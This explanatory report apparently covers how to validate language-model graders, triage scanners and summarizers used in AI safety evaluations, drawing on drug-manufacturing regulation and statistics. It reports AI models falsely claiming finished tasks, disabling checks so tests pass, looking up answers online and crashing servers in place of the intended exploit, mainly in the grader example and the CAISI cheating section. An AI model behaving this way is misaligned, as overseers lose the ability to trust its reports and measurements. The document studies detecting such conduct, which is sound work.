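When researchers compare prototypes, a grader can miss many harmful answers and still rank the prototypes correctly, provided that it misses the same share for each. Suppose two prototypes both give harmful answers 10 percent of the time, but the grader catches 90 percent of them from one and 70 percent from the other, perhaps because the second writes more politely. The reported rates will be 9 and 7 percent, and the team may spend a week studying an improvement that does not exist. For this use, it is probably enough for the team to read a few dozen answers from each prototype, spend an hour trying to fool the grader, and keep a short record of what they find. If somebody later copies the 7 percent into a release document, the grader's intended use has changed, and the company should run the risk test again even though the program is the same.

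People review only the transcripts that a triage scanner flags, so it is less safe than it looks. In the restocking example, by contrast, the qualified person checks all the material. The FDA has a closer parallel in software that handles defective products. One of its functions prompts staff to decide whether they need to correct or recall a product that has already left the factory. If the prompt fails to appear, a necessary recall may never start, so the FDA's hypothetical manufacturer rates the function high risk. A scanner also needs evidence that it flags the incidents it should, which means testing it on transcripts with known incidents and having people read some of the transcripts it did not flag.

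Summaries are easy to underrate too. The FDA's appendix includes an example of reporting software that combines data, makes graphs and writes reports, for which the manufacturer does no testing beyond the supplier's. That software is "not intended to inform quality decisions", whereas a summary for a safety committee is meant to inform a decision. The same example treats the functions that fetch the data for those reports as high risk, because bad data could hide a quality problem. The evaluator should therefore have people read the source material and list the findings the committee must know about, then check which ones the summarizer omits or plays down. It should also check for invented findings, although a committee is more likely to question an alarming claim than to notice a missing one.

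### Test tool or inspector

A developer who wants to test less could dispute the high rating for the release grader. The FDA classes tools that test or monitor other software as "supporting" software, which often carries lower risk, and a grader helps to test a language model, which is software. One of the FDA's low-risk examples, which resembles a grader, is a tool that builds test scripts from a user's actions so that the manufacturer can automatically test later changes to a production system's interface. A failure may delay updates but should not compromise safety, because the tool runs in a separate test environment, as graders usually do.

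However, the FDA says that software is generally high risk if it helps to "determine acceptability of product or process" with little or no further human review. This fits the release grader better, because the model under test corresponds to the factory's product, like the tablets under the camera. The supporting category is for tools that test the software a factory runs on, while the FDA counts automated inspection and testing as direct use.

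The FDA's reason for requiring less rigor for supporting software also doesn't apply to graders. It says that testing the production system often tests the supporting tool too. If a script builder is broken, someone will probably notice when they work with the interface. But if a grader calls a dangerous answer harmless, nothing in the ordinary course of work would lead anyone to look at the answer again. The script-builder example also considers only failures that cause delay. A tool that passed a broken interface would be more serious, and false passes are the main worry with a grader.

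A better reply from the developer would be that the grader is only one safeguard, since the company also hires people to attack the model and monitors it after release. The FDA lets manufacturers reduce testing when later inspections would catch the same fault. But the company has to show that its other safeguards would catch what the grader misses. If the monitoring system uses the same language model as the grader, it may well overlook the same answers.

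The supporting category does suit the grader that compares prototypes, because nothing it approves reaches the public.

### Human review in place of testing

In the restocking pair, a human check is enough to lower the risk. Evaluators often propose the same solution for graders, and the PIC/S draft of Annex 22, on AI in drug manufacturing, sets conditions for it. Under clause 3.3, a manufacturer that tests a model less because a person makes the final decision should write that person's responsibility into the intended use and monitor their training and consistency "like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 requires records of this work. Someone may have to review every output, depending on the stakes and how much the model has been tested.

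Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online, calls this a trade and considers the human side harder. He says most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently. Human review also takes a lot of time. At one minute per answer, a reviewer needs about four weeks of full-time work to get through 10,000 answers.

The draft accepts language models only in less important work, with qualified people responsible for the output. An evaluator who relied on clause 3.3 to justify a lightly tested release grader would be going beyond what the draft accepts.

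The main reason for doubt is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures do not carry over directly to a hospital, let alone to an AI laboratory.

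Training does not seem to eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. Those who got advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who got error-free advice. Since the comparison is with good advice, part of the gap could come from that advice helping physicians, and not only from bad advice misleading them.

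Evaluators can learn more from studies in which people checked labels. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had planted the errors. Workers caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31 percent of errors that broke one of the task's written rules. Every worker saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot separate automation bias from the difficulty of the task, but the low figure matters either way because a grader's mistakes are often misreadings of a rubric. If a grader wrongly cleared 100 dangerous answers and its reviewers caught 31 percent of those mistakes, they would miss 69.

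Beck and colleagues also found that workers rejected fewer suggestions when they had to supply the correct value themselves. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Many review forms also make rejecting more work than accepting, because they ask for a written reason only when the reviewer overrules the machine. It would be better to ask for a reason either way. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no real difference, but it was only 0.75 pounds. Workers who were more skeptical of AI did better.

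The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. In all four, experts did work suited to their field, and the bias was much weaker in studies that found it under similar conditions. Many of the other studies used online workers with no stake in the result. A security researcher who reads transcripts of hacking attempts for a living may do much better than Beck's workers, but the evaluator should measure this.

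Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what they are shown. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used an AI fact-checker to rate 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models, then gave people different parts of its output for the 280 sentences on which it was least confident. Search results and quoted evidence alone raised people's accuracy from 71 to 79 percent where the AI's verdict was right, and did no measurable harm where it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy rose further where the AI was right, but fell significantly below that of unaided people where it was wrong. By a later round, the raters had improved with practice and the evidence no longer helped. Showing them everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, now reduced their overall accuracy. An evaluator could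 apply this by showing reviewers the relevant passages of a transcript and hiding the grader's label until they have given their own.

In the same experiment, Jain and colleagues reduced the amount of human review by letting the AI decide the sentences on which it was confident and sending only the other 280 to people. Accuracy rose from 87.7 percent for the AI alone to 89.3 percent, and to 91.3 percent when people also had the AI's evidence. However, the researchers chose the confidence cutoff on the same sentences they used to report the result, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. The method also needs an AI whose confidence tracks its accuracy, and it doesn't correct mistakes the AI makes confidently.

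Some errors escape even a careful reviewer who reads every output. Bhandari describes a drug company's AI tool that rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. During a periodic review, he and the company compared ratings by site and noticed that the tool had never rated a problem at one site as high-risk. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products and looked for words such as "sterile", but this site did packaging. A grader could underrate harm in one type of transcript for a similar reason, so someone should regularly compare its labels across languages, task types and models under test.

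### The April 2026 warning letter

The warning letter Drapeau cites, the FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), was sent on April 2 to a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) reports that it was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. According to Outsourced Pharma (2026), it was the first with a separate section on the misuse of AI in drug manufacturing.

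The FDA objected to the company's failure to review the specifications, procedures and production records that its AI agents wrote, but not to its use of agents to write them. Inspectors also found that the company had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. The owner replied that she had not known validation was required, because the AI agent had never told her. If the company resumes production, an authorized person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI output it uses for such work.

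The letter is weak evidence about AI, because the inspectors also found insects and filth in the factory, and the company had not tested its finished products for microbes. It is more useful as an example of what review has to include. Proofreading the AI's documents would not have revealed that the AI had left out the validation step, so the reviewer needed to know independently what the law required. Similarly, checking every sentence of a safety summary against its sources can confirm that the sentences are true without revealing that the summary omits the worst finding.

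### A sample intended-use statement

An intended-use statement should be narrow enough to show which evidence applies. Drapeau contrasts two tasks for one model working on the same factory records. The model could find and summarize similar past problems for a human investigator, or determine the probable cause of a new one. Evidence that it does the first task well does not show that it can do the second.

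The following statement is for a hypothetical grader that looks for false claims of completion. In the data-migration session, for example, the model under test reported success although 12 records had failed.

- Instrument: Completion grader, version 3, consisting of one dated model version with its prompt, rubric and settings.
- Task: Decide whether the model under test told the user that it had finished a task when the tool results show that it had not. The permitted labels are "false claim", "no false claim" and "undecided".
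- Inputs: Complete English transcripts of simulated office and coding tasks, up to 60 pages long, with all tool results. These include rare cases such as partial success, errors that the model later fixed, and users who ask it to ignore errors.
- Decision: The release committee compares the rate of false claims for a new model with the rate for the current one. A significant increase blocks release.
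- Harmful errors: Missing false claims, especially if the grader misses more of them for the new model than for the current one.
- Process risk: High, because nobody reviews most of the labels.
- Human responsibility: Two trained reviewers read every "undecided" transcript and a random 200 of the others before they see the grader's labels. Each month the evaluation lead measures how many planted errors they catch.
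- Prohibited uses:
  - Grading transcripts in other languages, or transcripts with missing tool results.
  - Judging whether a false claim was deliberate.
  - Choosing which transcripts people will read.
  - Rewarding a model during training, since the model could learn to write false claims that the grader misses.
  - Comparing rates with those from an earlier version of the grader, unless both versions have graded the same transcripts.
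- Approval: An expert in agent evaluations signs and dates this statement before acceptance testing begins.

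## Testing a grader against human labels

Once an expert has signed the completion grader's intended-use statement, the evaluator can test whether the grader works as intended. The PIC/S draft Annex 22 sets out such a test. Its sections on acceptance criteria, test data and test execution (4, 5 and 7) suit almost any program that classifies things, including the language models that the draft excludes from critical uses.

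### From test plan to verdict

Somebody has to approve the test plan before the test begins. The plan contains a summary of the intended use, the metrics and acceptance criteria, a reference to the test data, a script of every step, and the method for calculating the results. An expert in the process is responsible for the acceptance criteria, which can differ between subgroups. Suppose the plan requires the completion grader to catch at least 90 percent of all false claims and at least 80 percent of each kind, and to leave at least 95 percent of honest transcripts unflagged.

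Finding test data is harder. PIC/S wants data that represents the intended use and covers every subgroup and rare variation, with enough items in each for meaningful results. These aims conflict when violations are rare. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommended a representative sample for this purpose in July 2026, but such a sample will then contain very few violations. If 2 percent of transcripts contain a false claim, a sample of 400 will include about eight such transcripts. A grader that catches seven of those eight could have a long-run catch rate anywhere from 53 to 98 percent.

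It is better to collect honest transcripts and false claims as two separate samples. Honest transcripts are plentiful, so the evaluator can draw them at random from ordinary runs. False claims have to come from wherever the evaluator can find them, such as earlier models, known incidents or sessions designed to provoke them. They should not come only from transcripts the grader has already flagged, because that sample would contain none of the grader's misses. PIC/S also discourages test data made with generative AI. Graders ordinarily read AI-written text, so here the clause is most useful as a warning against asking a model to write example false claims, which may be more blatant than real ones.

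Each subgroup needs enough test cases of its own. Suppose a grader must catch at least 80 percent of one kind of false claim to pass, and its true rate is 70 percent. It has a 24 percent chance of passing with 20 test cases of that kind, but less than a 2 percent chance with 100.

PIC/S asks for a labeling process that ensures a very high degree of correctness, such as independent checks by several experts. Test data should be prepared the same way as data in real use. If the pipeline cuts long transcripts to fit the grader, the test has to cut them the same way.

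Here are hypothetical results for 400 transcripts:

| Transcripts | Number | Correct verdicts | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim after an outright failure | 100 | 97 (97%) | 80% | Pass |
| False claim after a partial success | 60 | 45 (75%) | 80% | Fail |
| False claim after the user said to ignore errors | 40 | 38 (95%) | 80% | Pass |
| All false claims | 200 | 180 (90%) | 90% | Pass |
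| Honest transcripts, drawn at random | 200 | 190 (95%) | 95% | Pass |

The grader has failed, although both overall figures meet their criteria. Under the draft, the evaluator must document, investigate and fully justify any missed criterion, any departure from the plan and any failure to use all the test data, such as dropping six awkward transcripts. The evaluator could exclude partial successes from the grader's intended use and have people grade them, or improve the prompt and test again on new transcripts. PIC/S wants a record of which data the company has used for testing, when and how many times. This record would show if a grader had passed on its fifth attempt at the same test.

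### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose the evaluator goes ahead anyway and runs the grader on 10,000 transcripts, of which 200 (2 percent) really contain a false claim. If the overall rates from the acceptance test hold, the results will look like this:

| | Grader flags it | Grader does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No false claim | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
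| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

This is a confusion matrix, a table of true classes against a grader's verdicts. Four common statistics come from it:

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the grader flags: 180 of 200, or 0.90.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged: 9,310 of 9,800, or 0.95.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are right: 180 of 670, or 27 percent.
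- Raw agreement is the share of all verdicts that are right: 9,490 of 10,000, or 94.9 percent.

The grader flags 6.7 percent of transcripts, more than three times the true violation rate, and nearly three quarters of its flags are wrong. Honest transcripts outnumber false claims 49 to 1, so even a 5 percent error rate on them produces more false flags than correct ones. An evaluator who saw only the 94.9 percent agreement would probably be satisfied, even though a program that never flagged anything would agree with the truth 98 percent of the time.

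Cohen's kappa (κ) is the usual remedy. It subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each used the labels as often as they do now but at random:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance agreement is 91.6 percent, so κ is about 0.40. The program that never flags anything gets a κ of zero, as it should. But κ depends heavily on how common violations are. The same grader, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would have a κ of 0.85 on a test set that is half false claims.

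The F1 score, one of the draft's suggested metrics, combines precision and sensitivity and has the same weakness. For this grader it would be 0.92 on the balanced set and 0.41 at a 2 percent violation rate. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) screened 37 language models as judges of undesirable output, using 534 entries with roughly balanced labels, and required the larger models to have an F1 score above 0.9 to continue. The completion grader would have passed that screen, but most of its flags would still be wrong in practice. Sensitivity and specificity are safer to report because they don't change with the violation rate alone, although they can change if the violations become subtler.

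### A strong audit and a weak one

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tests whether language models refuse to help with research misconduct such as inventing data. The researchers gave 1,350 prompts to 16 models, which produced 21,600 responses. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each judged whether a response complied or refused, and they agreed on 96.3 percent of the 20,548 valid responses (κ = 0.942).

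Agreement between two language models could mean that they make the same mistakes, so comparison with human labels matters more. Three people independently labeled a stratified sample of 1,000 responses. Against their consensus, κ was 0.857 for GPT-5.5 and 0.868 for Claude Opus 4.7. Between pairs of annotators, κ ranged from 0.852 to 0.894, so both models agreed with the consensus about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

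The κ of 0.942 is probably slightly too high. With 96.3 percent agreement, it implies chance agreement of about 36 percent. Two raters who use two labels at similar rates have chance agreement of at least 50 percent, so the calculation seems to include the separate pair of labels that the judges used for harmless prompts. The judges had different instructions for those prompts and did not have to work out which were harmless. If the only question were whether a model refused, κ would be closer to 0.92. That is still high, but refusals and compliance were both common in this benchmark, so the audit gives little information about how the judges would do if only one response in 50 were a violation.

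A language model grader did much worse in a smaller validation, reported in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026). Reynolds wrote 18 test items about ambiguous instructions, such as a command that appears inside a quotation or a web page. Three models answered each item, giving 54 outputs. Reynolds labeled them all, and the grader then graded them. The grader agreed with Reynolds on whether the model had completed its task for 66.7 percent of outputs, the same rate it would have reached by answering "success" every time.

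For that label, κ was 0.26, with a 95 percent interval from −0.10 to 0.54. The interval is wide because Reynolds resampled the 18 items rather than the 54 outputs. Three answers to the same item tend to be similarly hard to grade, so they provide less information than three answers to unrelated items. Many evaluators would have resampled the outputs and reported too narrow an interval.

The judge also missed many cases that matter in a safety evaluation. It recognized none of the 11 partial successes, three of the seven outputs that broke a policy, and none of the 11 that Reynolds had labeled as risky. In a rerun with three judge models, each tested with and without the expected answer, no combination found more than two of the 11 partial successes. The judge with the highest agreement on task success, 77.8 percent, never used the label "partial", so all of its agreement came from the more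 common labels.

Reynolds also wrote the items and the expected answers, so some of the disagreement may come from one person's idiosyncratic labels. The original judge was a small model that runs on local hardware, and it graded 18 of its own outputs. The study doesn't suggest that GPT-5.5 would do as badly, but it does show that a grader can have an agreement figure that looks passable and still have almost no ability to detect what it is meant to detect.

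### Correcting the reported rate

An evaluator who knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity can work backward from the reported rate to the true one. Flags come from two places. If the true violation rate is θ, the share of transcripts that the grader flags correctly is θ × sensitivity, and the share that it flags wrongly is (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity). Adding them gives:

reported rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

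Collecting the terms in θ gives:

reported rate = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

θ = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the completion grader, this is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85, or 2 percent.

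Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply this correction to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They also show that the uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), and too low when the true rate is above it. For the completion grader, this threshold is one third. The uncorrected rate is therefore too high for models that rarely misbehave and too low for those that often do, which makes good and bad models look more alike than they are.

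The corrected rate is uncertain because the evaluator estimated the specificity from only 200 verdicts. Of these, 190 were correct, which gives a 95 percent interval from about 0.910 to 0.973. At the low end, the grader would wrongly flag 9 percent of honest transcripts, but it flagged only 6.7 percent of all transcripts, so the corrected rate comes out negative and the evaluator has to set it to zero. At the high end, the corrected rate is (0.067 + 0.973 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.973 − 1), or about 4.6 percent. Even with 10,000 graded transcripts, the evaluator can't tell whether the model never makes false claims or makes them in about 4.6 percent of transcripts.

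Lee and colleagues give a formula for the full interval, which also accounts for uncertainty in the sensitivity and the reported rate. With sensitivity estimated from 200 false claims, the interval runs from zero to about 5 percent. About 97 percent of the variance comes from the specificity, so labeling more false claims would barely narrow the interval, although it would still help show which kinds the grader misses. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, with perhaps ten labeled examples of each class, to find out where further labels would narrow the interval most.

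To estimate the rate to within one percentage point, the evaluator would need labels for roughly 3,700 honest transcripts. People could reach the same precision without the grader by reading a random 750 transcripts and counting the false claims, provided that they label them correctly. Automated grading with a grader of this quality is therefore a poor way to make a single measurement of the rate of a rare violation. A method called PPI++ combines human labels on a random sample with the grader's verdicts on all the other transcripts to reduce the noise. In this example, it would lower the number of human labels needed from 750 to about 600. The saving is modest because the grader's verdicts are only weakly correlated with the truth when violations are this rare.

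### Using one correction for several models

A grader is more useful if the evaluator can measure its error rates once and then correct the results for every new model. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays unbiased when the share of violations changes, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. PPI++ can become biased when that share changes if the human labels come from the old mix of transcripts.

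A grader's error rates may well change with the model under test. Suppose a new model also makes false claims in 2 percent of transcripts but writes more clearly, so the grader's specificity on its transcripts is 0.97. The grader will flag 4.7 percent of the transcripts. Correcting that figure with the old specificity of 0.95 gives a number slightly below zero, so the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the new model makes no false claims.

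Fiedler (2026) studied this problem in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* using Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The correction divides by J, so a weak grader magnifies every error in the inputs. In Fiedler's simulations, when a grader had a J of 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on another, applying the same correction to both made the comparison between them worse.

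Fiedler then had two language models judge how two others, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. In mathematics, each judge's J was fairly similar for the two models. In biology, one judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, where its verdicts were hard to distinguish from guesses. At worst, a shared correction gave a confident result that ranked the worse model above the better one.

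Fiedler recommends reporting J, with an interval, for each model. If the interval for the difference in J between models excludes zero, a shared correction can't be justified. If it includes zero, the correction may be acceptable, though a small sample can also produce that result. Reusing old human labels therefore saves much less work, because the evaluator needs new labels for each new model to check whether the old ones still apply.

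Another way to look for such differences comes from the AI Security Institute. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a form of regression that estimates the quality of the models and the bias of the graders together. In their simplest example, a fictional researcher and an automated grader both score the same 100 answers from 1 to 10. The statistical model assumes that each score reflects a position φ on a hidden continuous scale:

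φ = β₀ + β₁ × (+1 for the automated grader, −1 for the human)

The difference between the two graders is then 2β₁. In the simulated data it is clearly negative, so the automated grader is harsher than the researcher. If the difference is small, she can check whether it falls within a range she considers negligible, which is more useful than asking whether it is exactly zero.

Adding a term for the model under test shows which model is better after allowing for the grader's harshness. A combined term for grader and model shows whether the grader is more lenient toward one model than a human would be. If it is, using the same correction for every model can mislead. Terms for individual items help separate random disagreement from a consistent pattern, which a single κ can't do. The approach also gives ranges of plausible values, which matters with only 100 labels.

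The paper's examples use only simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how biased real graders are. An average difference can also hide errors that cancel out. A grader that is too harsh on harmless answers and too lenient on dangerous ones could have a β₁ of zero, so an evaluator who cares about missed violations still needs the confusion matrix.

### Errors in the reference labels

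Everything so far treats the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues do so explicitly, and assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by some procedure. When violations are rare, even careful people's labeling errors can give a good grader a poor score.

Suppose human readers catch 90 percent of false claims and wrongly mark 1 percent of honest transcripts. If 200 of 10,000 transcripts contain a false claim, the readers will mark 180 of those and 98 honest ones. Of those 278 transcripts, a perfect grader would flag only the 180 with false claims, so its measured sensitivity would be 65 percent and it would fail the acceptance test because of the readers' mistakes.

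A second independent reader removes most of these errors if the two readers make mistakes at random, but helps much less if both misread the rubric in the same way. For the completion grader, both readers might assume that a claim is honest if the model mentioned the error anywhere in the transcript, even in a log that the user never sees. An expert who settles disagreements won't see that case, because the readers agreed. To find out how often both readers are wrong in such cases, the evaluator could have the expert relabel a few dozen transcripts on which they agreed.

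To save time, evaluators sometimes recheck only the transcripts on which the grader and the human label disagree. This can raise the grader's score but never lower it, because each recheck either leaves a disagreement in place or turns it into an agreement. It also misses any mistakes that the grader and the human labeler share. Evaluators who don't have time to recheck every transcript should recheck a random sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements.

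### Matching an unmeasured human process

Clause 4.3 of the draft Annex 22 requires acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. Few evaluators have measured how well their human reviewers perform. They can do so by having those reviewers grade the 400 test transcripts under the usual time pressure and comparing the results with the experts' labels. If the reviewers catch 95 percent of the false claims, a criterion of 90 percent for the model is too low.

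In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at RAND compared five ways of setting up a grader. They used five language models and four sets of expert-scored work: 235 student essays, 48 answers about specialized biology, records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and 596 responses to harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They measured the average distance between the grader's score and the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale.

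The simplest setup, one prompt containing the experts' rubric, generally worked best. On HarmBench, GPT-4.1 with this setup was off by 9.8 percent of the scale, compared with 34.6 percent for Prometheus, an older model trained specifically for grading. More elaborate methods often made grading less accurate. When the researchers had a language model rewrite and expand the rubric, the error on HarmBench rose to at least 43 percent for every model. Automatic prompt optimization raised GPT-4.1's error there to 47 percent, perhaps because the researchers had tuned the prompt on artificial examples. This is a practical reason to be wary of generated data, as PIC/S is.

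For a human baseline, three administrative assistants graded 47 of the essays, and three research assistants with little training in biology graded the 48 biology answers. GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than the human graders' on the essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, though the biology difference was not statistically significant. Grading with GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as human grading.

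These results come close to satisfying clause 4.3 for an evaluator that currently employs nonexperts, though six people are a small baseline, as Dev and colleagues acknowledge. The results do not show whether the grader could replace experts, because the study used the experts' scores as the truth and did not measure how far a single expert's scores differ from them. Average distance is also a weak measure for safety work, since it counts a dangerous answer scored too low the same as a harmless answer scored too high. For the HarmBench scale, Dev and colleagues added up three people's yes-or-no votes and treated a middle score as a partly harmful answer, but it could equally mean that someone misjudged a clear case. They suspect that wrong labels are one reason these benchmarks can no longer show improvements in graders.

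Sometimes there is no human process to match, because nobody would have read 10,000 transcripts. The realistic alternative is then a team that reads a random sample. If the completion grader's only intended use is to estimate the rate of false claims, it fails clause 4.3, because a team reading 750 transcripts would estimate that rate more accurately than the grader with its 400 labels. The grader might still be worth having for other intended uses, such as finding examples for engineers to study, but those would have their own criteria.

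### Missing verdicts

A grader sometimes gives no usable verdict. It may refuse to discuss the material, its provider's filter may block the transcript, or the evaluator's code may be unable to parse its reply. Many pipelines drop these cases, which is reasonable only if they resemble the rest. In safety evaluations they often don't, because the worst outputs are the most likely to trigger a refusal or a filter.

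In the SciIntBench audit, GPT-5.5 completed 99.5 percent of its judgments and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 95.5 percent, so Meguimtsop and colleagues used GPT-5.5 for their main results. The reported κ of 0.942 excludes 1,052 responses, nearly 5 percent. That exclusion hardly matters in a benchmark where models comply with the most covert requests 72 percent of the time, but it would matter a great deal when measuring a rare violation. If a grader gave verdicts on 95.5 percent of transcripts and found violations in 2 percent of those, the rate among all transcripts could be anywhere from 1.9 to 6.4 percent, even if every verdict were correct.

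Missing verdicts can also decide whether a grader passes an acceptance test. Suppose a grader catches 170 of 200 false claims, misses ten and returns no verdict for 20. Its sensitivity is 94 percent if the evaluator excludes the blanks, which meets the 90 percent criterion, but 85 percent if they count as misses, which does not. Many reports omit which method was used. The completion grader's "undecided" label has the same problem. Sending undecided transcripts to people is a good use of the label, but a grader that declines every hard case will score very well on the rest. The test plan should therefore specify how to count blanks and undecided verdicts, and how many are acceptable.

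An evaluator who wants to know how often a grader will return nothing has to test it on the material it will grade. Biskupski and Kleber first checked whether each model could return a verdict in a simple structured format, and dropped those that did so in fewer than 90 percent of replies. To keep the models from refusing, they ran this check on 15 inoffensive entries about damage to a brand's reputation. OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini passed, but the researchers had to exclude them later, when content filters blocked entries that seemed harmful or illegal.

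Formatting failures are easier to deal with. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out a closing bracket or added a stray space, so Biskupski and Kleber made their code more tolerant of such errors and kept the model. That was sensible, but it makes the code part of the grader. If the evaluator changes the code after the acceptance test, replies that once counted as blanks may now count as verdicts, and the measured error rates no longer describe the system in use.

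## Testing triage and summaries for what they leave out

The worst errors of triage scanners and summarizers are omissions, which people can't see by reading the output. A grader's errors are easier to find because it labels every transcript, so anyone can check a random sample.

An evaluator therefore has to test a model that triages or summarizes either by looking through what it discarded or by checking whether its output includes facts known to be in the source.

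### Building and validating a scanner

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure based on practice at several evaluation organizations. Its worked example is a scanner for refusals, built with the open-source tool Inspect Scout.

1. Define the purpose. Models had scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises in which an agent has to find a hidden string called a flag. The researchers wanted to know whether something other than lack of skill was to blame.
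2. Prepare the transcripts. They removed empty and incomplete runs, which is normal practice but can hide something if a provider's filter cut a run short.
3. Explore them by hand. Some agents had declined key steps as too dangerous. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many different words.
4. Refine the question. "Why did the agent fail?" became "Did it fail because it refused?", with a list of signs to look for.
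5. Develop the scanner. It reads whole transcripts, since an agent may refuse at first and comply later, and chooses among four labels, from no refusal to persistent refusal. Early versions sometimes carried on with the hacking exercise instead of classifying it, so the researchers clarified the prompt.
6. Validate the scanner against human labels.
7. Use the results, for example to rerun the exercises that an agent refused.

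For step 6, a researcher labeled 400 transcripts. The scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals and chose the correct one of the four labels 99.0 percent of the time. It isn't clear which model produced these scores, because Dubois and colleagues say they validated GPT-5 as the scanner but attribute the results to Sonnet 4.

The figures are excellent, but they come from a test in which refusals were common. If the researchers calculated F1 for refusals in the usual way, a score of 0.998 requires a single error and at least 200 refusals among the 400 transcripts. A scanner for sandbox escapes might instead have to find 20 cases in 100,000 transcripts. After the test, the researchers also widened one definition to include agents that give up and call the task unsolvable, and ran the new version on the same 400 transcripts, which had by then become tuning data.

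Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to review a sample of non-detections as well when a scanner reports only what it detects. They list the right sample size for validating a scanner as an open question. They also say that human raters should ideally label a transcript before seeing the scanner's output. Meridian Labs' *Workflow*, a guide to Inspect Scout, says it is sometimes more convenient to add labels while looking at the scanner's results. Labeling this way may be fine during development, but not for an acceptance test.

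The tool's main metric, balanced accuracy, also needs careful interpretation because it averages sensitivity and specificity. A scanner that misses 40 percent of incidents but leaves 99 percent of other transcripts unflagged scores about 80 percent.

### The US search for cheating

In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, published the results of searching CAISI's old transcripts for cheating. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how evaluators implemented it, in a way that invalidates the measurement.

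| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of transcripts with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting known flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

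In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent random data until the server stopped responding.

In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three language models read each transcript along with a rubric, the original score and information about the intended solution. They rated their confidence in each suspected case of cheating from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases that averaged at least 5. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewer models that flag, for example, every internet search. People can remove false alarms and refine the rubric as they go, but they cannot easily find a kind of cheating that the models never flagged. Telling the reviewer models the intended solution made them much more reliable,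 particularly on capture-the-flag hacking exercises, where the flags can be hidden in many ways.

People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. This kept false alarms out of the table but could not add cases that the reviewer models had missed. CAISI acknowledges that false negatives are "still a possibility", and Hamin and Edelman label the percentages as lower bounds.

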